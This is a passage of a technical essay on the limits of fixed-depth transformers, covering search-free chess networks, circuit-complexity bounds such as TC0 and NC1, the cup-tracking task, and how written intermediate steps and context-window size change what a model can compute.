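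The argument's weak point is the step from an ideal predictor to a model that someone could build. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* objects that an argument about perfect prediction doesn't show when a feasible increase in size will make a model noticeably more intelligent, and that enthusiasts rely mainly on the observation that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2. Gwern had raised much the same doubt, calling the thesis "logically impeccable" but not convincing before GPT-3. The necessary text might not exist, or models might spend their capacity on surface facts. Gwern also knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively which abilities would appear at which loss.

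The widely cited jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 appears to have cut loss by about a quarter, from about 2.3 to 1.73 nats. Gwern's figures show it falling by half, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits and the second appears to use natural logarithms. A fairly modest improvement in prediction therefore accompanied a large change in what the model could do, which is encouraging for scaling but shows how poorly loss tracks ability.

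Chinchilla predicted a collection of mathematics problems slightly better than Gopher did, with 1.111 bits per byte against 1.142, but its results on MMLU's mathematics questions were mixed. It scored 31.9 per cent against Gopher's 23.7 on high-school mathematics, and 32 per cent against 37 on college mathematics. Differences of a few points in one subject may be due to chance, but random guessing gives 25 per cent, so neither model could do much mathematics. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) also calls loss an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks.

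A low average loss doesn't guarantee that a model can prove theorems. A long proof may consist mostly of routine lines but depend on a single idea. A model that predicts every routine line but misses that idea will have a very low average loss and still fail to prove the theorem.

### Chess in sixteen layers

Defenders of scaling can accept that even a competent model has to fit its calculation into a fixed number of layers. GPT-3 could not divide integers of every length in one pass, because longer numbers need more steps, but it could write dialogue and mostly working code. Perhaps much of what people call intelligence takes fewer successive steps than long division. Training could also carry out a long calculation in advance, over a great many examples, and leave the network with a quick way to approximate the result.

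Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested that possibility in chess. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used the engine Stockfish 16 to score every legal move in every position. Stockfish searches through possible continuations, and it had 50 milliseconds for each move. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves, which would take a single computer process more than 24 years. They then trained transformers to predict the score, expressed as a probability of winning, from the position and the move alone.

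The largest network had 270 million parameters in 16 layers. To choose a move, the software runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest predicted score. These forward passes don't depend on one another, so the chain of successive steps is still only 16 layers long.

The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human opponents on Lichess, which is grandmaster level according to the paper. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, nearly matching DeepMind's AlphaZero with search. Memorisation can't explain this, because only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in the training data. In chess, at least, a network can learn a surprisingly large part of what a search would find, although Byrnes doubted that a network could jump straight to the right first step in proving an arbitrary theorem.

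The network's blitz rating against humans overstates its strength in some ways. Each player in blitz has only a few minutes for the whole game, so the human opponents could not think deeply either. Against other programs on Lichess, the network's rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups of players may not be comparable, that people resign lost games that programs would continue, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

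The network has two other weaknesses because its input describes the current board but not the earlier moves. First, it cannot detect that a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. The team's software checks whether the next move would cause such a repetition, but the network still cannot plan to avoid one. Second, in overwhelmingly won positions, many moves receive nearly the same top score, and the network may switch between winning plans without finishing the game. When the five best moves all score above 99 per cent, the software therefore uses Stockfish, a search-based chess engine, to choose among them. The rated player thus had some help from search, but only in games it was already winning.

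More layers and parameters did not close the gap to Stockfish. Among smaller networks with the same total number of parameters, puzzle accuracy was 79.5 per cent with eight layers, 81.3 with 16 and 79.5 with 32. The deeper networks were also narrower, so the comparison doesn't isolate depth. In an internal tournament, going from 136 million to 270 million parameters raised the rating from 2259 to 2299, while the Stockfish version that had produced the training data was rated 2711. With that rating gap, the larger network's expected score against Stockfish would be about one point in every twelve games.

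Search still makes a good network play much better. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns by playing against itself, rated 2418 in the same tournament using its better network without search, and 2858 with search. That network was not a transformer, but the gain supports Sutton's pairing of search with learning.

Later work has strengthened the single-pass result. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, describes a network designed for playing strength that recognises fortresses, defensive set-ups that a stronger opponent cannot break. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the Leela team's networks of similar size beat theirs with less computation. BT4, a more recent Leela transformer with 15 layers, also chooses its move in one pass. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes it as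 grandmaster level without search and reports that it won all five games against a human rated above 2100, though such a player is far below a grandmaster.

These networks only play chess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reported that no language model was known to have reached competition level in chess by reasoning in words. The chess results show what the architecture can do after specialised training, but they do not show what a general model learns from text.

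### What compression costs

A chess position always fits on 64 squares, and Ruoss and colleagues could describe each one with 77 tokens. Many other problems have no such limit. In the cup task, five cups allow ten possible swaps of two cups, so there are 10²⁰ different lists of 20 swaps. No network could store an answer for each list, so it would have to find a shortcut, and one that works for 20 swaps may not fit into the same layers for 20,000.

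A defender of scaling can correctly answer that matching a professional doesn't require unlimited length, but it still matters how much the network must grow for each extra step. Scaling can probably keep up with the problems that people actually solve if that growth is small, but if each step multiplies the network's size, even a much larger budget would let it handle only slightly more steps.

The chess networks also depended on Stockfish, which had already done the searching and scored their training examples. Ruoss and colleagues note that a network trained this way is unlikely to do much better than Stockfish. Mathematicians have no equivalent engine that can reliably score the next step in an unfinished proof of an open problem. Somebody or something has to find proofs before training can compress the skill of finding similar ones. Compression can make a known method fast, but it does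 much less to explain how a single pass would discover one.

### If language models do stall

Scott Alexander defends short timelines without relying on any of this. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he supposes that LeCun and other sceptics are right and that general intelligence needs a new paradigm as important as the transformer. He then estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for *a* years will probably last about as long again. The chance that the wait ends within *t* years is

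$$P(\text{wait}\le t)=\frac{t}{a+t}$$

The transformer arrived nine years earlier, so the chance of an equally important advance is 50 per cent within nine years and 25 per cent within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 per cent after about five years. He expects little further delay, because the computing power to train large models already exists and laboratories would switch as soon as the old method stopped improving.

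The calculation is only as reliable as its rule, which relies on one past interval and ignores how hard the missing idea might be. Alexander believes that language models are still improving with scale. But his fallback argument is about when some AI will reach general intelligence, and it would hold even if transformers never did, so LeCun could accept it without changing his position.

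## What a fixed number of layers cannot compute

Circuit complexity makes the argument about depth precise, and the cup task is a convenient example. Five cups, labeled A to E, start in places 1 to 5, and *n* is the number of swaps in the list. The model must now give the whole final order in a single forward pass. If the list swaps places 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 4, then 3 and 5, the order changes from ABCDE to BACDE, BCADE, DCABE and finally DCEBA.

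### Circuits, size and depth

In complexity theory, a circuit is a network of simple gates that turns input bits into an output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses a single input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is also the time the circuit takes if gates work in parallel.

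Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for every length *n* and ask how size and depth grow with *n*. Three classes of problem matter here, and all of them allow circuit size to grow only polynomially, or no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate may have any number of inputs.
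- TC0 also allows majority gates.
- NC1 allows only AND, OR and NOT gates with at most two inputs each, but the depth may grow in proportion to log *n*.

Each class contains the one before it. TC0 is strictly larger than AC0, because no AC0 family can compute the majority of *n* bits. Theorists generally assume that NC1 is strictly larger than TC0, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that it is still open whether TC0 contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

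TC0 is also more powerful than it may sound. Its circuits can add *n* numbers and multiply or divide numbers with thousands of digits. Long division by hand takes more steps as the numbers get longer, but TC0 circuits can handle longer numbers by adding gates without adding depth. The number of steps in the usual method is therefore a poor guide to the depth a problem requires.

### Why a forward pass fits into TC0

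Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a family of TC0 circuits can compute whatever a transformer computes in one pass. They assumed that the vector at each position fits into *c* log₂ *n* bits, where *n* is the input length and *c* is a constant. For a million tokens, log₂ *n* is about 20, so each vector can hold the addresses of a few other positions but not the whole input.

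Their proof relies on lookup tables. A string of *c* log₂ *n* bits can take only *n*ᶜ different values, since 2 to the power of *c* log₂ *n* is *n*ᶜ. A circuit can have one AND gate for each value and one OR gate for each output bit, so it can compute any function of such a string in depth 3, however complicated the function is. The circuit for the whole transformer then works as follows:

1. A table turns each token and its position into the starting vector (depth 3).
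2. In each layer, tables compare every position with every other, all in parallel (depth 3).
3. Majority gates add up the *n* scores for each position, which AND, OR and NOT gates cannot do in fixed depth. Call the depth of this addition *s*.
4. Tables divide each score by the total and multiply the result by the corresponding value (depth 3).
5. Majority gates add up the *n* weighted values (depth *s*).
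6. Tables compute the feed-forward part (depth 3).

A transformer with *d* layers therefore becomes a circuit of depth

$$3+(9+2s)\,d$$

and *n* does not appear in the formula. The six-layer model from the opening section becomes a circuit of depth 57 + 12*s*, for ten tokens or for ten million.

Only the circuit's size grows with the input, and in this proof it can be very large. A vector of 512 numbers with 16 bits each has 8,192 bits, so for an input of *n* = 1 million tokens, a full lookup table would have about *n*⁴¹⁰ rows. An engineer would build ordinary arithmetic circuits instead. The theorem requires only that the size be bounded by some polynomial in *n*, which is one sign that it has little to do with practical sizes.

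Merrill and Sabharwal's proof allows any rule for computing the attention weights that respects the limit on bits. The circuit family in the proof is also uniform, which means that a single simple program can construct the circuit for any input length *n*. In this proof, the program uses memory proportional to log *n*. Without uniformity, a family could contain an unrelated circuit for every length, and such families can solve some problems that no algorithm can.

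*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) largely rules out the limit on bits as the source of the weakness. Its proof covers softmax attention even if the number of bits grows as any polynomial in *n*, which is far more precision than real hardware offers. It also covers average-hard attention computed without rounding, in which the positions with the highest score share all the weight equally. That result applies only to models with rational weights and no layer normalisation (a step that rescales the vectors). The paper also uses a stricter uniformity condition, which requires the program to answer questions about the circuit's wiring in time proportional to log *n*.

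Less precision makes the transformer weaker, as the table shows.

| Attention | Precision | Class that contains the transformer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax or average-hard | Fixed number of bits | AC0 | Survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta |
| Any rule within the bit limit | Proportional to log *n* bits | TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Softmax | Polynomial in *n* bits | TC0 | Chiang |
| Average-hard | Exact | TC0 | Chiang |

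Real models represent numbers with a fixed number of bits, so the top row describes them most literally. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, explain that softmax weights must add up to one, so if a model spreads them over too many positions, each weight rounds to zero. They found that such a transformer, without position encodings, is exactly as powerful as a machine that can never return to a state it has left. Tracking cups requires returning to earlier states, because making the same swap twice restores the earlier order.

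At fixed precision, failure on long lists can be proved without the conjecture. With only two cups, the task is to tell whether the number of swaps is odd or even. This is the parity problem, which provably lies outside AC0. The conjecture is needed only for models whose precision grows with the input.

Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the bound to parallelism, the property that made transformers much faster to train than recurrent networks. They conjecture that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits, and call this the parallelism tradeoff.

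### Why five cups are hard

The TC0 bound rules out the cup task only if the task lies outside TC0. The reason to think it does comes from *Bounded Width Branching Programs* (Barrington, 1986), which studies programs that read one input bit at a time and are in one of five states at each step. Barrington proved that such programs, at polynomial size, recognise exactly the problems in NC1. This refuted an earlier conjecture, and it is surprising because five states are too few even to count from zero to five.

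Shuffles can be used to compute logic. Let *X* and *Y* be two statements, each true or false, and let σ and τ be two shuffles of the five cups. We can write a list with four entries: do σ if *X* is true, do τ if *Y* is true, undo σ if *X* is true, undo τ if *Y* is true. If either statement is false, its two entries do nothing, the other two cancel, and the cups end where they began.

If both statements are true, all four shuffles take place, and they need not cancel. Suppose σ moves every cup one place to the right, with the last cup going to place 1, and τ moves the cup in place 1 to place 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. The order then goes from ABCDE to EABCD, ACEDB, CEDBA and DCAEB. Every cup has moved, so you can tell from the final order whether *X* and *Y* are both true, which means the list has computed their AND.

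*X* and *Y* can be the results of shorter lists, so the trick can be repeated for AND gates that feed into other AND gates. Adding a fixed shuffle at the end turns a result into its opposite, which gives NOT, and OR can be built from AND and NOT. Each level of gates makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth log₂ *n* becomes a list of about *n*² shuffles, or about a million for 1,024 input bits. The construction needs at least five cups because with four or fewer, repeating the trick eventually produces shuffles that always cancel.

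A simple translation therefore turns every problem in NC1 into a cup problem, and the cup problem is itself in NC1, so theorists call it complete for NC1. Unless TC0 equals NC1, every transformer of fixed depth fails at the cup problem once the list is long enough.

Several less artificial tasks are equally hard. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves this for tracking five or more objects through a video, and *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) for working out a chess position from a starting board and a list of moves. The chess networks of Ruoss and colleagues avoided the problem because they received the current board, not the moves that led to it. Chiang's example is evaluating a formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1). A transformer can check that the brackets match in a formula of any length, but deciding whether the formula is true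 is NC1-complete.

### Combining moves in pairs

The cup task can, however, be solved in fewer steps than there are moves. The first two moves in the opening example combine into one rule: place 1 receives the cup from place 2, place 2 the cup from place 3, and place 3 the cup from place 1. The last two combine into another rule, which swaps places 1 and 4 and places 3 and 5. Neither rule depends on where any cup is, so both can be worked out at the same time. Applying the first rule turns ABCDE into BCADE, and applying the second turns that into DCEBA, the right answer. This takes two rounds of combining instead of four successive moves.

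With 1,000 moves, the method takes ten rounds, which successively leave 500, 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 rules. In general, a list of *n* moves takes log₂ *n* rounds, rounded up, so doubling the list adds only one round.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, showed how to build this method into a transformer. Their result applies to every regular language, a term for the yes-or-no problems that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading the input once. The cup task needs a machine with 120 states, one for each order of the cups. For inputs of length *n*, they construct a transformer with

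$$4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+5$$

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. A list of 1,000 moves needs 45 layers. By the same formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 moves and 80 layers for about 262,000. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, figures that leave out the rounding.) A second version repeats one block of eight layers log₂ *n* times and then runs nine more. It needs 89 layers for 1,000 moves, but it uses the same weights for lists of every length.

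Doubling also works for graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point in a network to another. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman et al., 2025) uses this problem as a simple stand-in for multi-step reasoning. A transformer can first record which pairs of points are directly linked, then which are connected by a path of at most two links, then four, then eight. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ layers for *n* points, so 38 layers are enough for 1,000 points.

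The construction requires a long context because it adds *n*³ blank tokens to the input as working space. For 1,000 points, that is a billion tokens. A context window of a million tokens would be full at about 100 points. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that a model with 80 layers could handle 2.1 billion points, but this accounts only for the number of layers, not the size of the context window.

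### Depth against width

A wider network could save rounds by combining more moves at once. Combining ten at a time would handle 1,000 moves in three rounds instead of ten. But any sequence of moves amounts to one of 120 rearrangements, so a table that merges ten rearrangements needs 120¹⁰ entries, or about 6 × 10²⁰. Better methods may need less width, but Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC0 even if its width grows as a polynomial in *n*. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the width needed for the cup task at fixed depth must therefore grow faster than any polynomial.

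Voting among many short answers fails for a similar reason. Mirtaheri and colleagues proved that the voting procedure is a TC0 circuit, so under the usual conjectures it cannot solve connectivity with polynomially many answers of fixed length.

Merrill and Sabharwal also compared the effects of depth and width by training transformers on 100 million lists of even shuffles of five objects (shuffles that an even number of swaps can produce). One set of models had between 6 and 24 layers and vectors of 512 numbers. The other set had 6 layers and vectors of between 128 and 1,024 numbers. They trained each size of model several times and recorded the longest list on which the best run still reached 95 per cent accuracy.

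The length *n* that a model could handle closely followed these two lines, where *d* is the number of layers and *w* the width:

$$d=4.8\log_2 n-15.8,\qquad n=7.2\log_2 w-41.7$$

On the first line, every 4.8 extra layers double the length, so going from 6 layers to 24 raises it from about 23 shuffles to about 313. On the second line, doubling the width adds only about seven shuffles. If that line continued far enough, a six-layer model would need vectors with hundreds of trillions of numbers to match the 24-layer one.

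The trained networks also did much better than the construction guarantees. At 24 layers, the construction's formula covers only 16 moves, while the fitted line gives 313. The networks had to be right only 95 per cent of the time, but the gap still suggests that the formula's number of layers is sufficient but far more than a model needs at these lengths.

### What the theorems leave open

A statement about all sufficiently large *n* sets no limit at any particular *n*. For lists of up to 1,000 moves, there is a transformer that never fails, and adding four layers raises the maximum to 2,000. GPT-3's 96 layers would be enough for about four million moves, if training could find the right weights. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledged in 2022 that their results do not rule out practical transformers solving hard problems when the input is fairly short.

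This weakens the argument that a model can't do a task with more dependent steps than it has layers. Byrnes imagined a gadget that takes 500 insights to understand. If insights combined as neatly as cup moves, 41 layers would be enough. They may not, because pairing steps works only if two steps together can be described about as briefly as one. Pairing doesn't help with Lunt's Collatz example, because whether the rule halves or triples a number depends on the number it has just produced, and the cases that a combined rule must distinguish grow exponentially with the number of steps. Lunt's example is therefore better than his general claim about layers.

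Even transformers whose depth grows with log *n* probably cannot solve some problems, such as deciding whether a set of rules of the form "if A and B, then C" leads to a contradiction. Merrill and Sabharwal note that such transformers cannot solve this problem in general unless NC = P, which would mean that every problem with an efficient step-by-step solution also has a fast parallel one. Following rules to their consequences is much closer to theorem proving than shuffling cups is, so this problem is a better example for those who argue that there is a ceiling, although the result is about sets of rules that can grow without limit.

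The theorems also concern exact answers in the worst case, so a model that gets 99 lists in every 100 right counts as a failure, though it might still be useful. For cups the worst case is not unusual, since anyone can disguise a hard list as a random one by inserting random shuffles and their reversals between the moves. Mathematics is different, because human mathematicians would also fail if judged on worst cases. Merrill and Sabharwal's list of impossible problems includes satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula true. No known algorithm solves every case of it efficiently on any kind of machine, and finding short formal proofs is just as hard in the worst case.

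TC0 is only an upper bound, so a problem inside it may still be too hard for a transformer. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared the predictions of seven theories with the performance of small trained transformers and of large language models with reasoning switched off. Judged by membership in TC0, 17 of the 19 tasks should have been easy and the other two, both versions of graph connectivity, should have been hard. The small models learned only some of the 17, and the predictions were correct for 10 of the 19 tasks overall. For the language models, they were correct for 4 of 17. The predictions for the two graph connectivity tasks held in every experiment, so TC0 seems to predict which problems are hard more reliably than which are easy.

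For theorem proving, no single-pass prover of fixed depth is likely to handle logical derivations of every length. But a mathematician's proof has a finite length, and none of these theorems establishes how many layers would be too few for it. The theorems also don't apply to a model that can read its own output. Merrill and Sabharwal state that their formal setup excludes decoders whose next token depends on their earlier output.

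## What writing out intermediate steps adds, and what a finite context leaves out

A model that is allowed to write before it answers can solve the cup task by recording the order of the cups after every swap. Suppose each of the 120 possible orders has its own token. The model can then work out each new order from only the last one it wrote and the next swap in the list. A table with 120 × 10 entries covers every combination of order and swap, however long the list is.

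The transformer gains a form of recurrence by reading back its own output, because each order it writes goes back in at the first layer. A list of 1,000 moves therefore gets 1,000 successive passes through all the network's layers.

The model also has to find the right move in the list each time. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, constructed a transformer that does this by counting. After *k* steps, it spreads its attention evenly over *k* tokens, only one of which carries a 1, so the average is 1/*k*. It turns this into the vector (1/*k*, 1, −1/*k*, −1), scaled to length one, and compares it with a vector made in the same way for each move *j* in the list. The dot product of the two vectors is

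$$\frac{jk+1}{\sqrt{(j^2+1)(k^2+1)}}$$

which equals 1 only if *j* = *k*, so the best match is always the right move. But the margin shrinks quickly. At the third step, the next move in the list scores 0.997, and at the thousandth it falls short of 1 by only about 5 × 10⁻¹³. Distinguishing the two takes about 40 bits of precision, and many real models use 16.

Even the averaging can fail on real hardware. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that the 16-bit number format of Meta's Llama 2 has no value between 256 and 258, so the model cannot spread its attention evenly over 257 tokens. A trained model may well find its place in the sequence another way, for example by numbering the moves as it goes.

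### How much each additional step buys

The theorems relate what a model can compute to the number of tokens it may write before answering, as a function of the input length *n*. The table assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that numerical precision grows with log *n*.

| Written steps | What the model can compute | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC0 | Li and colleagues |
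| Proportional to *n* | All regular languages, including the cup task | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Proportional to *n*² | Also whether a path of one-way links joins two points | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | Merrill and Sabharwal |

Writing out only logarithmically many intermediate steps adds little because a circuit can try every possible text at once. For an input of *n* = 1,000,000 tokens, log₂ *n* is about 20. With two possible symbols per written token, there are about a million possible texts of 20 tokens. A circuit can run the model on all of them in parallel, discard those the model would not have written, and read the answer from the one that remains. A larger vocabulary allows more texts, but their number is still polynomial in *n*.

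By contrast, a logarithmic number of extra layers is enough for the cup task. A layer works on every position at once, so it can hold all 500 rules that remain after one round of pairing 1,000 moves. A model that writes out its steps has to write a token for each rule. Ten rounds of pairing would take 500 + 250 + 125 + ... = 1,001 tokens, so pairing needs no fewer tokens than writing the order of the cups after each move.

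With polynomially many steps, a transformer can solve the problem about rules of the form "if A and B, then C", which even models whose depth grows with log *n* probably cannot solve. It still cannot solve satisfiability in general unless every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly (P = NP), but neither could any other program running in polynomial time. Polynomial time is also a generous standard for feasibility, and Merrill and Sabharwal comment that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical.

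### Simulating a Turing machine

The result about polynomial time depends on simulating a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite set of rules and a tape divided into cells. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under its head, writes a symbol there, moves the head one cell left or right, and may change its internal state.

A transformer has nowhere to keep the tape, so in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction it writes a log of changes. Each token records the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. To find out which symbol is now under the head, the model:

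1. adds up all the earlier moves to get the head's current position;
2. looks for the most recent step at which the head was in that position;
3. reads the symbol that the machine wrote at that step.

Suppose the head starts at cell 0, writes X and moves right, writes Y and moves right, then writes Z and moves left. The moves add up to 1, so the head is at cell 1. It was last there at the second step, when it wrote Y, so it now reads Y. A feed-forward layer then applies the machine's rules, and the model writes the next token. The model writes *t* tokens to simulate *t* steps of the machine, plus those for the final output.

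The proof assumes a transformer that differs from standard ones in four ways. Attention goes equally to the positions with the highest score and ignores the rest, precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length, no position can attend to itself, and layer normalisation can act on a selected part of a vector. At least the first assumption seems not to be essential. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof by Jiang, Hahn, Zetzsche and Lin that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can simulate any Turing machine, though still with growing precision and no limit on how much the transformer writes.

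Li and colleagues reach a similar result without growing precision. Their transformer evaluates a circuit by writing the output of one gate per token, so *T* written steps are enough for a circuit with *T* gates. It stores the circuit's wiring in its position encodings, so it needs longer vectors for longer inputs and may use a quite different circuit for each input length. The freedom to change circuits lets it solve slightly more than the polynomial-time problems.

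### The permutation experiment

Li and colleagues also tested written steps by training transformers from scratch to compose a list of random permutations of five objects, which is the cup task with arbitrary shuffles in place of swaps. The networks had vectors of 512 numbers and eight attention heads, and they varied in their number of layers. Training ran for up to a million updates, each on 64 new lists, so memorising lists would not have helped.

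Without written steps, accuracy was about 20 per cent in most cases, no better than guessing a number from one to five. Only the networks that wrote down the result after each permutation solved the task well. A written solution counted only if the network predicted every token correctly, given the correct tokens before it. A network that can do this would write the same solution unaided if it always chose its most probable token.

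Li and colleagues trained another group of networks to predict the same intermediate results while reading the list, but did not let them read the results back. These networks failed to solve the task well, which suggests that reading the results back helped, beyond the extra information in training. An earlier experiment by Jason Wei and colleagues, who popularised chain-of-thought prompting, fits this explanation. When they had a model write a row of dots in place of its reasoning, it did no better than when it answered immediately, although the dots gave it extra passes, because they carried no results from one pass to the next.

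The 24-layer networks that Merrill and Sabharwal later trained could track about 313 shuffles without writing anything, so the score of 20 per cent is not a general limit on single passes. Li and colleagues were mainly interested in shallow networks. They also trained separate models for each list length, so their experiment doesn't test whether a network trained on short lists can handle longer ones.

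Writing out intermediate steps also gave a large advantage on repeated squaring, where each number is the remainder when the square of the previous number is divided by a prime. Cryptographers rely on the assumption that this can't be sped up by working in parallel, but a single-layer transformer can do it if it writes down every result. Lunt's Collatz example also computes each number from the one before, so a model that writes down each number can get through the 111 steps one easy calculation at a time.

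### Problems that need many steps

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems also imply lower limits on how much a model must write. For an input of *n* tokens, an ordinary computer can simulate a transformer that writes *t* tokens in time roughly proportional to *n*² + *t*², because the transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Complexity theory guarantees that some problems require time *n*⁴ on a computer. To solve one of these, a transformer must write at least about *n*² tokens, or around a million for an input of 1,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors.

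For more familiar problems, the limits usually depend on unproven assumptions. The cup task needs more than logarithmically many steps if TC0 and NC1 differ. Context-free grammars describe nested brackets and most programming languages. Linearly many steps are not enough to recognise every language these grammars define, unless there is a parsing method much faster than any known. Kolaitis and Sengupta also cite a 2025 paper by Bavandpour and colleagues on lower bounds for transformers with hard attention.

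Mirtaheri and colleagues obtained more concrete limits by simplifying the model. They assume that each written step can only reveal the neighbours of one point in a graph. The graph consists of two separate paths, each *L* links long, and the task is to decide which of two endpoints lies on the same path as a given starting point. With *L* − 1 steps, an algorithm can always find the answer. With (*L* − 2)/2 steps or fewer, it is right exactly half the time, and taking a majority vote over repeated attempts does not improve its accuracy. For paths of 100 links, 99 steps are therefore enough, but 49 are no better than guessing.

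### One long chain or many short ones

Another of their graphs has *d* stages, each with a short route of *l* links and a long route of 2*l* links to the next junction. In the simplified model, an algorithm that can follow only links it has already discovered nearly always succeeds with slightly more than 2*ld* steps when *d* is large. With slightly fewer than 1.5*ld* steps, its advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially as *d* grows, even though the shortest path has only *ld* links. Shortening the chain by a little over a quarter can therefore force a majority vote to use exponentially many chains to compensate.

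Mirtaheri and colleagues proved this exponential gap only for the simplified model, but small transformers showed much the same pattern. The researchers trained four-layer networks on graphs that also had dead ends, some to write only the shortest path and others to write out a full search, including the wrong turns. On graphs with five stages, the networks that wrote out a search always found a valid path, while those trained on shortest paths never found one when they always picked the most probable next token.

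The second group could not see far enough ahead to tell a good turn from a bad one. If it guesses, such a network has three ways to go at the start and four at each later junction, so its chance of finding the shortest path is

$$\frac{1}{3\times 4^{d-1}}$$

or one in 768 for five stages. A program that checks each attempt would need about 2,300 attempts for a 95 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. For ten stages, it would need about 2.4 million.

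Three open language models with 32 billion parameters behaved similarly on a smaller graph. They needed roughly a thousand tokens of reasoning before they did better than guessing, partly because they began by describing their approach. Voting among several answers helped only after that point. Once the chains were long enough, lengthening them further helped less and less, and it was better to spend tokens on additional attempts.

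A proof checker makes repeated attempts more useful, because the system needs only one success rather than a majority. Even so, a prover that stops before it can reach the key step will rarely succeed, and the number of attempts needed may grow exponentially with the number of choices it has to guess.

### The context window as memory

In the theorems about written steps, the model can reread everything it has written, which would require an enormous context window for long computations. But a computation can take many steps while using little memory. To test a formula against every way of making its 50 statements true or false, a program must check about 10¹⁵ combinations, yet it only needs to store the formula and the current combination.

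Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that a transformer of fixed size with a window proportional to *s* tokens can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to *s*. This holds as long as the input fits in the window and there is no limit on how much the model writes.

The transformer can do no more than this, because a computer can imitate it while storing only the last *s* tokens. Li and Wang show that it can do this much by treating the window as a queue, in which each new token pushes out the oldest. Just before the oldest token leaves, the model reads it together with the newest token, which records the machine's current state. The model then writes either the same symbol again or a changed one. This keeps the contents of the tape circulating through the window, so nothing the machine still needs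 is lost. The construction requires only one layer with one attention head.

The construction assumes hard attention and a position encoding that marks the oldest token, so the encoding has to change if the window grows. It also produces many tokens, because each step of the machine may require cycling the whole tape through the queue. A computation with *t* steps and *s* cells of memory can take on the order of *t* × *s* tokens. A million steps with 10,000 cells would take about ten billion tokens, which would cost $750,000 at GPT-6 Astra's list price of $75 per million output tokens, excluding input. Li and Wang leave open whether the number of tokens could be reduced to the order of *t* without enlarging the window.

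For theorem proving, the result means that a model whose context window can hold a proof and the work of checking it could, in principle, find that proof by trying every text of the right length. But with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵³⁰ texts of 100 tokens, so a prover depends far more on choosing good candidates than on being able to try them all.

Li and Wang suggest a better method, Levin's universal search, which a fixed transformer could also carry out. It runs all possible programs side by side, giving shorter ones a larger share of the time, and checks their answers. For problems whose solutions can be checked, such as theorem proving, it is slower than the best possible program only by a constant factor. That factor roughly doubles with each extra bit in the program's length, so it is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for a 1,000-bit program. A tiny transformer can therefore have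 "general reasoning ability" in theory and still be useless for mathematics in practice.

### "Only a finite-state machine"

A real window has a fixed size. If it holds a million tokens and the vocabulary has 200,000 entries, its capacity is

$$1{,}000{,}000\times\log_2 200{,}000\approx 17.6\text{ million bits}$$

or about 2.2 megabytes. Ordinary prose uses much less of this. At the 0.7 bits per character that Gwern gave for human prediction, and with about four characters per token, a full window of English contains about 2.8 million bits of information. The key-value cache adds nothing to these totals, because it can be rebuilt from the text.

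With fixed weights and a fixed rule for choosing tokens, the text in the window determines everything the model does next. Formally, such a model is a finite-state machine, with one state for each possible text. Critics sometimes conclude that it can't really reason or compute, regardless of the theorems about Turing machines.

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, support the formal part of this claim. They argue that the usual proofs of Turing-completeness don't apply to any single deployed model, because they let the window or the precision grow with the length of the problem. Each proof really describes a family of ever larger transformers. For a model with both fixed, they found that its power depends on what the harness does when the window is full:

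- If the harness uses compaction, replacing old text with a summary, the system can recognise only regular languages. It cannot check additions of every length or recognise every palindrome.
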